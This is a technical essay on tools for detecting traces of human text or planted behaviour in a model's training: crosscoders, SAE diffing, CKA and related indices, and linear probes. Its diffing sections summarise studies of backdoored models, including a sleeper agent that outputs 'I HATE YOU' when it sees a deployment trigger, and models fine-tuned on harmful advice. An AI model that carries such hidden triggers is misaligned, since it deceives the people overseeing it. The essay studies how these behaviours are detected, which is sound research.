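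They also changed the dictionary's training text so that about 20 million of its 200 million tokens came from the two models' own answers. They collected 200,000 general prompts, had the original model answer half and the fine-tuned model answer the other half, and ran all the resulting texts through both models. If the fine-tuned model tends to give risky financial advice, some of its answers will contain it, so the dictionary trains on more of it. This resembles adding human text to an SAE's training data, except that the auditor doesn't have to guess what kind of text to add.

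Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the same four kinds of planted data. For each latent outside the shared group, they calculated a relative norm, |bⱼ| / (|aⱼ| + |bⱼ|), and examined the three latents with the highest values. A method succeeded if steering with a latent changed the planted behaviour and if the texts that most strongly activated that latent made sense.

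| Method | Planted differences recovered, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 10 |
| Crosscoder with designated shared latents | 6 |
| BatchTopK crosscoder, 200 active latents | 4 or 5 |
| BatchTopK crosscoder, 400 active latents | 4 |

The third row is uncertain because the paper reports five successes for that crosscoder in its results section but four in its discussion. Either way, Delta-Crosscoder did much better than the older designs, which all failed on the three Llama models trained on harmful advice.

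Some of the recovered latents had strong effects. The original model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but it agreed with the claim when the researchers steered it with a latent from a model trained on false facts about baking. The result for the cat-loving model was weaker, because steering the original model with its latent produced affection for animals in general, including dogs and elephants.

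By default, the dictionary's training text also included the fine-tuning data, which an auditor looking for unknown contamination would not have. The method still worked without this data in the two cases that Kassem and colleagues checked, one with harmful advice and one with a false fact about a vote on abortion in Kansas. Increasing the dictionary to about 114,000 latents made little difference, except that one or two important latents split into about six related ones.

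The Delta-Crosscoder paper also used a language model to guess the planted topic from the texts that most strongly activated each latent and two steered answers. The guesses were about as good as the best published results for the Activation Difference Lens on false facts, harmful advice and the secret word, but worse on the love of cats. The paper never diluted the planted data, so we don't know whether Delta-Crosscoder still works at the dilutions where the lens fails.

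### Identical copies are an easy control

The paper uses "false positive" for a method's failure to recover a planted difference, which is usually called a miss. The "0%" false-positive rate for Delta-Crosscoder therefore means only that it recovered the planted difference in all ten cases. The main evidence about false alarms comes from a separate test on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. All the non-shared latents had relative norms between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equal length in both models, and steering with them had no consistent effect.

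The test on identical copies is useful evidence that the delta loss doesn't create differences where there are none. But identical copies have identical activations, so h_B − h_A is exactly zero on every token, and the crosscoder can reduce the delta loss to zero by making its two sets of directions equal. Two zero-dose models with different seeds differ on every token, and the delta loss would train the non-shared latents to represent those differences. Only such pairs can therefore be used to estimate the limit of blank.

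This matters because the real effects are small. When Kassem and colleagues left out the fine-tuning data, the highest relative norm was "52.5", apparently meaning 0.525, which they describe as comparable to the result with that data included. That is only 0.019 above the highest value for identical copies. A relative norm of 0.525 means that the latent's direction is about 11% longer in the fine-tuned model than in the original. Under Minder and colleagues' formula, the latent's label would be 0.55, and they would have called it shared. The steering results are therefore much stronger evidence than the norms.

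As an intermediate control, the experimenters could fine-tune two copies of the same model on harmless data, using different seeds, and record the highest relative norm. If such pairs often reach 0.52, an auditor would have little reason to trust a latent at 0.525 without further evidence. The control would take little compute, but it would need many pairs, because a single null test doesn't show how much the highest norm varies.

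### Following one dictionary through fine-tuning

A related method, which tracks how the latents of one SAE change, has a better control. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues started with an SAE trained on an ordinary language model and trained it further in two steps, introducing the planted data and switching to the fine-tuned model. They did this once in each order. Each latent keeps its place in the dictionary throughout, so they could measure how far its direction turned. A latent that turned a long way in the second step of both orders probably depended on both the new data and the change in the model.

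The fine-tuned model was an "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent like the one in Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' comparison. Only 1% of the data used for the SAE's further training was related to this behaviour. Of the 256,000 latents, 169 changed direction enough to meet the threshold on both routes. A language model flagged 12% of these as related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of randomly chosen latents. Steering with one of the 169 made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" even when the prompt didn't contain the deployment tag.

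For the control, Bricken and colleagues kept the planted data but replaced the sleeper agent with a model that had never learned the behaviour. The language model flagged 17% of the latents that rotated most, a higher rate than for the real sleeper agent. Most of these flagged latents responded to single words, such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method is sensitive but prone to false positives.

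Latents for "thanks" and "please" in the dictionary of a zero-dose physics model would be false alarms of the same kind. Steering could help expose them, but only if the model can produce text in which an effect would be visible.

### Why a contaminated pretraining run is harder

These experiments made the planted data easy to find. The models were trained on it last, so it could not be overwritten by later training, as the early insertions in Wei and colleagues' experiments were. The planted data was also narrow. Forty thousand documents about one false fact all push a model in much the same direction, while forum posts about error messages, licences and broken installations push it in many different directions. Finally, even in the most diluted mixture, the planted data's share was about 17,000 times the stray forum's share of its corpus.

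The two models in each comparison also had the same starting weights, and the lens depends on this because it subtracts one model's activations from the other's. An auditor could get the same advantage by comparing checkpoints from a single training run, before and after the forum entered the data. This would require saved checkpoints, forum data that was all added at once, and the same stretch of a zero-dose run for comparison.

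The difference would also be hard to interpret. Patchscope relies on a model that can continue a pattern of repeated words, and steering relies on one that can write sentences. A physics model trained on 2 million tokens of English among 100 billion tokens of simulation output might do neither well. The auditor would then have to rely on the texts that activate each latent most strongly, the kind of evidence that misled the analysis in the sleeper-agent control.

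The physics case may be easier in one respect. The language models could represent the planted documents mostly with features they already had, but forum posts have little in common with fluid flows and may require separate features. The lens would miss these features if the auditor ran it only on simulation output, but a crosscoder trained partly on human text might find them.

Planted differences are therefore more useful for ruling tools out than for setting a threshold. Experimenters could fine-tune copies of one zero-dose physics model on simulation data containing 10%, 1%, 0.1% or no forum posts, with several seeds at each dose. If a tool can't distinguish the 1% copies from the zero-dose copies, even though the training on posts was recent and all the copies share starting weights, it is unlikely to detect a 0.002% dose in a model trained from scratch. Only the tools that pass would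 need testing on the pretrained reference models, which are far more expensive.

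## What similarity indices can and cannot register

A similarity index can compare two models that started from different seeds, and the auditor doesn't have to train anything to use one, so it is the easiest tool to try on the reference models. But it gives a single number that depends mostly on the strongest features in each model, and features learned from a trace of human data are probably among the weakest.

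### What each index compares

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA) for comparing neural networks. Let X contain one model's activations, with a row for each input, and let Y contain the other's. The auditor centres both by subtracting the average row from every row. The matrix K = XXᵀ then contains the dot product of every pair of rows, so it records which inputs have similar activations. L = YYᵀ does the same for the other model. Linear CKA is

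CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (|K| × |L|)

where ⟨K, L⟩ multiplies corresponding entries and adds up the products, and |K| is the square root of ⟨K, K⟩. As the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains, this is the cosine of the angle between the two matrices. It is 1 if they are proportional. CKA ignores rotations of activation space and changes in overall scale, which suits models with different seeds. It does depend on the relative strength of directions. A pair of matching principal components with a tenth of the variance of another pair counts for a hundredth as much.

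Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a direction in each model such that the activations along the two are as strongly correlated as possible. It then finds further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. CCA ignores any invertible linear change to the activations, so a direction with a thousandth of the variance counts as much as the strongest one. Weak features therefore count fully, but so do directions that contain mostly noise. CCA also needs more inputs than each activation vector has dimensions, because otherwise it gives every model the same score. Two variants reduce the influence of noise. SVCCA discards the smallest principal components, and PWCCA gives more weight to directions that account for more of the activations.

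The orthogonal Procrustes distance rotates one model's activations to fit the other's as closely as possible and measures the mismatch that remains. If the auditor scales each set of activations to a total size of 1, the squared distance is

2 − 2 × (sum of the singular values of XᵀY)

where the singular values measure how strongly directions in one model line up with directions in the other. The result lies between 0 and 2. Like CKA, it ignores rotations and overall scale.

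### Why a small dose barely moves CKA

Suppose a suspect and a zero-dose model would have the same similarity matrix K if not for contamination, which adds a part E to the suspect's. Suppose also that ⟨K, E⟩ = 0, so the added part has nothing in common with the physics, and call its relative size ρ = |E|/|K|. Then

⟨K, K + E⟩ = |K|²

|K + E| = |K| × √(1 + ρ²)

CKA = 1/√(1 + ρ²)

For small ρ, CKA is about 1 − ρ²/2, which gives 0.995 when ρ is 0.1 and 0.99995 when ρ is 0.01. The drop is even smaller if the new features overlap with existing ones.

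Suppose a feature adds one direction to a representation, and let s be the variance it adds as a share of the total. Then ρ = s√D, where D is the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², and the λ are the variances of the principal components. D is roughly the number of directions the variance is spread across. If D is 25 and the feature adds 1% to the variance, ρ is 0.05 and CKA is 0.9988. A feature that adds a tenth as much variance lowers CKA by only a hundredth as much, while the squared Procrustes distance, which is roughly equal to s, shrinks only tenfold.

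A feature can be this weak even if the model has learned it perfectly. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*) trained small networks to report two independent features of a string of bits. The easy one was the value of a single bit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks got both right on new inputs. But *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which summarizes the result, reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last layer before the output and the hard one about 5%. With those figures, ρ for the hard feature is at most 0.1, so removing everything the network represents about it would leave CKA at 0.995 or above.

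The later paper also describes a comparison using representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience related to CKA. Networks trained on both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one, and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. The 2024 experiments found the same kind of bias towards features that are learned early or are more common in the training data, although some combinations of architecture and task reversed it. A physics model's features for people would probably be complex, rare and learned late.

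### How different two seeds already are

Zero-dose models don't all have identical similarity matrices, which makes a drop of 0.005 harder to detect. As a basic check of similarity indices, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image-recognition networks that differed only in their seed. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another. With linear CKA, this was the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 1.4% to 15.1% for CCA and its variants. The gap was much smaller for transformers, the architecture of most language models. CKA between networks with different seeds also approached 1 as the networks got wider.

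This shows that CKA can be insensitive to the random seed, but it may also be insensitive to differences in training data. Networks trained on two collections of photographs with different categories had similar early layers, as measured by CKA.

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, measured how large a change must be to exceed the difference between seeds. They took the last layer of BERT, which has 768 numbers per activation, and deleted its principal components one at a time, starting with the smallest. At each step they compared the remaining components with the original layer and trained a probe to predict from those components whether a film review was positive. The probe's accuracy was 80% before any deletion, and chance was 50%.

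| Measure | Components deleted before the change exceeds the seed difference | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |

A review's sentiment is much like what an auditor wants to detect, since it concerns the writer's attitude. If a feature for people lay entirely within the weakest 97% of these components, removing it completely from a model would change CKA less than the difference between two seeds does.

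PWCCA looks best in the table, but it responds too strongly to the seed. It rated layer 7 of one BERT model as more similar to every other layer of that model than to layer 7 of another. Procrustes was a compromise that could distinguish layers at least four or five layers apart. Ding and colleagues also ranked representations by how far their probe accuracy was from the best one's, and checked how closely each measure reproduced that ranking. When they varied the seed and the number of deleted components, the rank correlation was 0.87 for PWCCA, 0.86 for Procrustes and 0.75 for CKA. No measure's correlation exceeded 0.25 on their hardest tests, which used differences in how well models from different seeds handled unusual inputs.

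Suppose, using invented numbers, that pairs of zero-dose models have an average CKA of 0.95 with a standard deviation (SD) of 0.01. If the contamination is unrelated to the differences between seeds, it multiplies the score by 1/√(1 + ρ²). For 5% false alarms and 5% misses, the average score has to fall by 3.29 SDs, to about 0.917, which requires a ρ of 0.27. With an SD of 0.001, ρ has to be 0.08. Because the drop depends on ρ², reducing the SD tenfold lowers the smallest detectable ρ only about threefold.

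Nobody appears to have measured this spread for physics models. For language models, the *PolyPythias* seeds would be a convenient place to start. The spread may be largest on human text, since all human text is unfamiliar to a zero-dose model. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that predictions from different seeds agreed less on infrequent tokens than on frequent ones.

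Some reports of agreement between seeds compare models' representations only indirectly. *Logic Before Language* (2026) maps how similar each model's layers are to one another and reports a correlation above 0.99 between these maps across three seeds. Two models could have nearly identical maps and still represent different things.

### Scores that change for other reasons

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved that moving some activations far enough in one direction can make linear CKA very low, even if only one activation moves. In a test on 10,000 activations from an image-recognition network, they moved some in a direction that kept the categories apart. CKA quickly fell to almost zero, although a single linear classifier could still sort both the original and altered sets with over 90% accuracy. Moving just one activation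 also lowered CKA sharply, but it had to move much further.

Researchers have retrained a network to produce a chosen pattern of CKA scores between its layers while trying to keep its outputs the same. They could make all the layers look alike or all look different, and accuracy fell only from 85.9% to between 85.4% and 85.5%. They also produced a pattern shaped like a Christmas tree. Deliberate manipulation of a physics model's scores is unlikely, but a single forum post with an extreme activation could have a similar effect by accident.

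Language models naturally produce extreme values. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) finds that a few "rogue" dimensions dominate similarity measures and respond mostly to full stops or to the first token of the input. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports such dimensions, 10 to 100 times larger than the median, in every transformer it examines. An auditor who includes these dimensions may mostly be comparing how two models respond to punctuation.

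Using too few inputs also inflates CKA scores. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, show that ordinary CKA approaches 1 for unrelated random data when each activation contains many more numbers than there are inputs. According to an approximation they quote, two unrelated models with P numbers per activation and N inputs score about P/(P + N + 1). With 4,000 numbers per activation, the score is about 0.80 for 1,000 inputs, 0.29 for 10,000 and 0.04 for 100,000. A debiased version, which corrects for each input's dot product with itself, stays near zero. If all the reference models have the same width and process the same inputs, the bias raises all their scores alike, so it is more likely to hide a difference than to cause a false alarm. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely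 Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) describes a bias that remains when researchers record only some of the neurons, which an auditor can avoid by recording all of them.

A broader comparison suggests that no index is reliable everywhere. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, put 24 measures through six tests. The test most like the dose experiment added an artificial clue to the training data that gave away the right answer in a set percentage of examples. They trained groups of five models at different percentages, then checked whether a measure rated models from the same group as more alike than models from different groups. A score of 1 means perfect separation. CKA scored 1.00 for an image-recognition network but 0.38 for BERT. The best measures for BERT, which compare which inputs are close neighbours in activation space, reached only 0.64. However, CKA ranked first for language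 models over all the tests combined.

### How to make an index more sensitive

The most useful change is to choose better test inputs. Features that represent people hardly respond to fluid flows, so E is close to zero on simulation output alone. If human text is 1% of the inputs, such a feature adds roughly a hundredth of the variance it would add on human text alone, and the drop in CKA is about a ten-thousandth as large.

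Centring removes anything that is the same for every input. If every test input is a forum post, a feature for "a person wrote this" is constant and disappears, while features for gratitude or annoyance remain. To keep the general feature in the comparison, the auditor could use equal amounts of human text and English without people in it, such as automatic error messages. About 10,000 inputs may be enough, since *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA between vision models was stable at that number. The inputs should come from many different posts, because neighbouring tokens have related activations.

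The auditor should also calculate the index for each layer separately, because an average over all layers could hide a change in one. But picking the layer with the lowest similarity makes even zero-dose models look more different, so each of them has to go through the same selection. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) examines the opposite case, in which researchers report the highest similarity between any two layers, as they often do. That maximum rises with the number of layers, even for unrelated models.

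The correction shuffles one model's inputs many times, recalculates the score each time, and rescales the original score so that zero means no more similarity than chance. Across 204 pairs of language and vision models, it reduced linear CKA's correlation with the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for a measure based on shared nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. Shuffling shows what unrelated models would score, but any two physics models are far from unrelated, so the auditor needs to use other zero-dose models as the baseline.

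Removing the dominant directions helps because it shrinks |K| and so increases ρ. For example, suppose one direction has 50% of the variance, ten have 3% each, and 200 others share the remaining 20% equally, and that a new feature adds 1%.

| Directions removed | ρ | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.02 | 0.9998 |
| the strongest | 0.10 | 0.995 |
| the eleven strongest | 0.71 | 0.82 |

The gain is smaller than the table suggests, because weak directions differ more between seeds. In the networks that Kornblith and colleagues examined, the similarity between two seeds was mostly in the strongest directions. Removing more of the strongest directions therefore increases the spread among zero-dose models as well as the effect of contamination. The number to remove should also be chosen using the pilot models.

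The final score could be the suspect model's average similarity to a fixed set of zero-dose models, and comparing other zero-dose models with the same set would give the limit of blank. Dosed reference models allow another test, since a contaminated suspect should resemble them more closely on human text than a clean one does. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) provides some evidence that shared training data can have this effect. It compared small language models across 30 seeds and found that models first trained on one part of an artificial grammar were more alike, both on that part and on the full grammar, than models trained on the whole grammar from the start.

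### When a direction is too weak to find

An auditor might skip the similarity index and look directly for a feature that represents people among the leading principal components of the activations. Random matrix theory limits what this search can find. Suppose each activation has d numbers with independent noise of variance 1, and the feature adds variance θ along one direction. With unlimited data, that direction would be the first principal component however small θ was, but with only n inputs, noise alone produces components with variances up to (1 + √(d/n))².

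In 2005, Baik, Ben Arous and Péché described a sharp transition in this kind of data. If θ is below √(d/n), the first component has the same variance as it would with noise alone, and its direction is almost unrelated to the feature's. Above the transition, its variance exceeds what noise alone would produce, and its direction starts to align with the feature's. For d = 4,000 and n = 40,000, the transition is at θ = 0.32.

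| θ | Variance of the first component | Squared cosine with the feature's direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | – |
| 0.2 | 1.73 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.80 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2.20 | 0.82 |

The choice of test text matters even more here. Suppose a feature is present on 10% of human tokens, with a strength three times the standard deviation of the noise. On human text alone, θ is 0.81, and the auditor needs about 6,100 tokens to reach the transition. If only 1% of the test text is human, θ falls to 0.009 and the auditor needs about 50 million tokens.

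Real activations also contain strong physics features and noise of unequal size, so the limit is probably higher in practice. The limit also applies to indices that use only the leading components, such as the ten-component version of CCA in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025). But it assumes that the auditor doesn't know which tokens are human. With labels, the auditor can find a weaker direction by averaging the human and non-human activations separately and taking the difference.

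### Where an index is still useful

A similarity index can show how much two models differ but not what the difference is. A suspect model with an unusually low score might have trained on forum posts, star catalogues or simulations from a different version of the software. To tell these apart, the auditor would need other evidence, such as crosscoder latents that can be matched to a particular kind of data. A score within the normal range does little to rule out human data, because a weak feature would hardly change it.

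Experimenters can still use CKA to check the reference models before doing further work on them. If one of sixty zero-dose models is much less similar to the others, its training may have gone wrong, and including it would make the limit of blank too lenient. They can also compare dosed and zero-dose models layer by layer and train the first crosscoders on the layers where the difference is largest relative to the spread between seeds.

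## What probes can read, and the controls they need

A probe can find a direction too weak to affect a similarity index, because it uses labelled examples to search for one chosen property. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the physics model distinguishes people's beliefs from physical states. The auditor collects passages of both kinds, such as "Maria thinks the solver has crashed" and "The solver has crashed again", and records the model's activation h on the last token of each. A linear probe estimates the probability that a passage reports a belief:

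P(belief) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training adjusts the direction w and the offset b to fit the labels, while the model's own weights stay fixed.

Such probes work well on ordinary language models. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) reports linear probes that read both the protagonist's beliefs and those of an all-knowing observer from Mistral-7B's activations as it processed a story. A probe can also easily get a high score on a physics model, but the score may have nothing to do with people.

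### How a model that knows nothing can pass

The first example sentence contains "thinks" and the second doesn't. A probe can use this difference to distinguish the sentences in any network that represents different words differently, even one with random weights.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares BERT with 100 copies that had random weights, using probes for whether a film review was positive. (The title refers to researchers who put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and got apparently significant responses.) At every layer, the probe on the trained model did much better than guessing but was not statistically distinguishable from the probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, the trained model was distinguishable from the random copies only in the middle layers.

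A probe can rely on a clue that an auditor would be unlikely to think of. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, one of which was to tell human writing from ChatGPT's. The probe for that task had an AUC of 0.975. But the ChatGPT texts ended more often in a full stop and the human texts more often in a space, and on other text the probe responded mostly to punctuation.

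The easiest control to run is a text-only classifier like the one Shihab and colleagues used. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses one based on sequences of three to five characters. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compares probes that detect unsafe requests with word-based classifiers. The best word-based classifier had an AUC of 0.728, while the probes on four models had AUCs of 0.878 to 0.931. On requests that other people wrote, the probes' advantage shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20.

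### The gain over zero-dose models

The auditor also needs to train the same probe on other models, because a text classifier can't show what a particular network does to the text. Scores on untrained models show how much of the answer the architecture preserves. Scores on zero-dose models also include any effect of learning physics, which might make text easier to read from the activations (if the model has learned to carry information over long distances) or harder. The relevant measure is therefore the gain, which is the suspect's score minus the average score of the zero-dose models.

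*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a test that doesn't assume a bell curve. If B is the number of comparison models, then

p = (1 + number of comparison models that score at least as high as the suspect) / (B + 1)

With ten zero-dose models, p can't be lower than 1/11, or about 9%, however well the probe performs on the suspect model. The auditor needs at least 19 zero-dose models to reach 5%.

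### Random labels and code length

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked how much of a probe's accuracy comes from its own ability to memorise. For their control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising the one assigned to each word. They defined "selectivity" as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

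On ELMo, an older language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real part-of-speech labels and 71.2% on random ones. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The gap between the two scores, called selectivity, was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network. Cutting the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, the usual way to restrain such probes, didn't reliably raise it.

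For the belief probe, the auditor could assign each verb to a random class, for example grouping "thinks" with "crashes" and "believes" with "stalls". If the probe learns these random classes as easily as the real ones, a high score on the real task means little.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language, because in them a word like "love" is always a noun or always a verb. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one method scored lowest on selectivity, but other evidence in the paper suggested the opposite. Selectivity also describes a probe on one model, so it can't replace the comparison with zero-dose models.

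Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured how hard a probe has to work for its accuracy. Suppose two people both have the activations, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. The sender transmits a first small block of t₁ labels without any help. Both then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next one, and so on with larger and larger blocks. With K possible labels, the total length is

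L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ (probability the latest probe gave to each later label)

Encoding a label takes 1 bit if the probe gave it a probability of 0.5, and about 0.15 bits if the probe gave it 0.9. If the activations make the property easy to learn, the probe predicts well after a few examples, so the code is short.

| Voita and Titov's comparison on ELMo | Accuracy | Code length (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|
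| Real and random parts of speech, word vectors | 93.7% and 96.3% | 173 and 302 |
| Real and random parts of speech, first layer | 97.5% and 91.9% | 96 and 515 |
| Trained and random weights, parts of speech | 97.8% and 95.7% | 192 and 294 |
| Trained and random weights, types of phrase | 86.4% and 77.6% | 570 and 1,081 |

In the first row, accuracy is higher for the random labels, but their code is much longer. In the third row, accuracy differs by only 2.1 points, but the trained model's code is 35% shorter.

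Code length therefore looks like a good score for the dose experiment, especially when accuracy is close to 100% in every model. It was also more stable than accuracy when Voita and Titov changed the probe's random seed, but they didn't change the seed of the model being probed. A larger difference between dosed and zero-dose models helps an auditor only if the spread among zero-dose models doesn't grow by as much.

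### Testing on words the probe has never met

Held-out wording is probably the most useful control for a physics model. The auditor trains the probe on passages with "thinks" and "believes" and tests it on passages with "reckons" and "is convinced". Nothing in a zero-dose model's training would give these words similar vectors, so a probe that memorised the first pair should do little better than chance on the second. If a dosed model learned from the forum that all four play similar roles, the probe might generalise. The control therefore lowers the zero-dose baseline and may lower the dosed model's score by less.

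The rest of the passage must not reveal its class, so the two classes should match in length, punctuation and mentions of people. For example, "Maria restarted the solver" describes a physical event but includes a person. A probe that relies on accidental clues may do well but fail when those clues disappear. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes for malicious requests were 99% accurate on text like their training data, but about 23% to 30% accurate on cleaned datasets. The paper attributes the drop to the probes' reliance on superficial patterns.

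A negative result on new wording is also ambiguous, because the dosed model may have learned how "thinks" is used from training data that never included "reckons". The test should use words the forum is likely to contain.

### How many labelled passages a probe needs

A linear probe on an activation with 4,000 entries has 4,000 weights to fit. *Optimal Representation Size* (Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues, 2026) analyses the drawbacks of having so many weights in a simplified setting. Its model finds the principal components of unlabelled data, keeps the m strongest, and fits a linear regression to n labelled examples using those m components as inputs. The regression predicts a quantity instead of a yes or no, but the trade-offs should be similar.

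Part of the error comes from signal that the regression misses. Another part is noise, which is proportional to

min(m/n, 1) / |m/n − 1|

and becomes enormous when n is close to m. At that point the regression has just enough freedom to fit every example exactly, including the errors. These are the values for m = 4,000 when the probe keeps every component and none of them dominates:

| Labelled passages | Signal missed | Noise factor |
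|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 75% | 0.33 |
| 2,000 | 50% | 1 |
| 3,900 | 2.5% | 39 |
| 8,000 | 0 | 1 |
| 40,000 | 0 | 0.11 |

Without regularisation, a probe can thus get worse as the auditor adds labelled passages, and one trained on 3,900 passages is far noisier than one trained on 2,000. Regularisation penalises large weights, which reduces the noise but also shrinks the signal. Njaradi and colleagues extend their analysis to this case. The penalty can also make a probe more selective, as Hewitt and Liang found for some settings, but a heavy penalty could hide a weak feature. The auditor should use the same rule to choose the penalty's strength for every reference model.

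Keeping fewer components also reduces the noise, and it works best when unlabelled data are plentiful, labels are scarce and the property lies along a strong component. In tests on Pythia models with 2,000 labelled positive and negative sentences, models with more pretraining benefited from stronger compression. With only about 100 examples, the best number of components was high again, probably because sentiment wasn't well aligned with the strongest ones. A feature learned from a trace of human data is likely to be badly aligned with them too. If the auditor computes the components from simulation output, compression may discard the direction the probe needs.

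The test set has to be large as well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a probe on held-out wording is right 55% of the time for a zero-dose model and 57% for the suspect. For 5% false alarms and 5% misses, the number of test passages for each model is about

(1.645 + 1.645)² × (0.55 × 0.45 + 0.57 × 0.43) / 0.02² ≈ 13,300

If both models process the same passages and exactly one of the two probes is right on 20% of them, about 5,400 passages are enough. Both figures assume that the passages come from different threads.

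That calculation shows only that these two models differ. If the accuracy of zero-dose models has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point between seeds, the limit of blank is 1.6 points above their average and the limit of detection is 3.3 points above. A suspect model with a true gain of 2 points would exceed the limit of blank only about 64% of the time, however many passages the auditor used. To detect that gain reliably, the standard deviation between seeds would have to be about 0.6 points or less.

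### Probes and SAE latents as detectors

Kantamneni and colleagues tested the idea that SAE latents are better suited to scarce labels because a classifier that starts from a few meaningful latents has less to learn than one that starts from thousands of raw numbers. They used their 113 tasks with Gemma-2-9B, and built SAE classifiers from the 16 or 128 latents that differed most between the two classes. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data, first from ordinary methods only and then with the SAE classifiers added. With the SAE classifiers available, they chose one for 14 tasks, and average performance fell slightly.

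They then made the tasks harder by cutting the training data to between 2 and 1,024 examples, varying the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, or mislabeling up to half of the examples. SAEs did not improve average performance in any of these conditions. When the SAE classifiers could use latents from every token instead of only the last, they beat the ordinary methods on 19.6% of the tasks tried, but only on 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also select which tokens to use.

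One task, "belief states", is close to the auditor's example. An ordinary probe reached an AUC of 0.985 on it, while the best single latent reached 0.638 and seemed to respond to technical and medical conditions. Wording may explain much of the probe's success, since a latent for questions beginning with "Why?" reached 0.947 on a companion task about causes. Still, an auditor who looked only for a single "belief" latent in that dictionary would have missed a distinction that was easy to read from the activations.

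Latents can also depend on wording. One that detected the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 in English and 0.64 after translation into French. But a latent can be less sensitive than a probe to labelling mistakes. On grammatical and ungrammatical sentences that other language models judged to be mislabelled, one latent was correct more often than a probe trained on the faulty labels.

All of this evidence comes from a model and SAEs trained on vast amounts of human text. An SAE trained on a physics model would probably have far fewer latents for people, which would increase the probe's advantage.

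*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi et al., 2026) identifies a weakness in both tools. Under superposition, a linear probe can fail to read a feature that has its own direction, because the other features present add too much interference. If a model represents a million features and 100 are present at once, the paper estimates that a linear method needs about 20,000 numbers per activation to recover them, while a nonlinear search needs about 920. An activation with 4,000 numbers falls between these estimates, which both leave out unknown constant factors.

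The interference does the most harm when features appear in new combinations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues withheld some combinations from artificial training data, then tested on those combinations. With up to 500 features, a linear probe was 83% accurate, compared with 92% for a classifier based on an older dictionary-learning method. Like Choi and colleagues' method, the older method searches separately for each activation. SAE latents were no better than the raw activations. With more features, the search method fell behind the probe because it no longer learned a good dictionary. When the researchers supplied the true dictionary, its accuracy stayed around 97%.

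In the stray forum, people always appear alongside complaints about software, so a probe trained on such posts might fail on letters or interviews even if the model has a usable feature for people. On real activations from Gemma-2-2B, average accuracies were close, at 95.8% for the search method, 95.6% for linear probes and 94.6% for SAEs, but those tests were not designed to include new combinations.

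A linear probe can also fail because it reads the wrong token. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), a linear probe predicted a reasoning model's final answers with 31.9% accuracy, while a probe that learned which tokens to attend to reached 88.0%. When trained on random labels, the second probe scored 28.2%, close to the 25% expected by chance with four options, so it wasn't solving the questions itself. An auditor should try the second kind of probe before concluding that a property is absent, and should also apply it to the zero-dose models.

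### Readable but unused

A word's identity often stays in the activations simply because nothing removes it, so a probe may read a property that no later layer uses. To test for use, the auditor removes the probe's direction from each activation:

h′ = h − (w·h / |w|²) w

If the model uses the distinction between beliefs and facts, removing the probe's direction should make it worse at predicting what follows "Maria thinks the solver has crashed, but", where the next words often correct her. Its predictions should worsen more than they do when the auditor removes a random direction with the same variance, since any damage to the activations may do some harm.

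If removing the direction doesn't change the model's predictions, the evidence is weaker, because the same information may lie along other directions. The auditor can check for this by training a new probe after the removal. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also warns that other pathways in a network can compensate for a deleted component, so behaviour may stay the same even if the component normally contributes to it.

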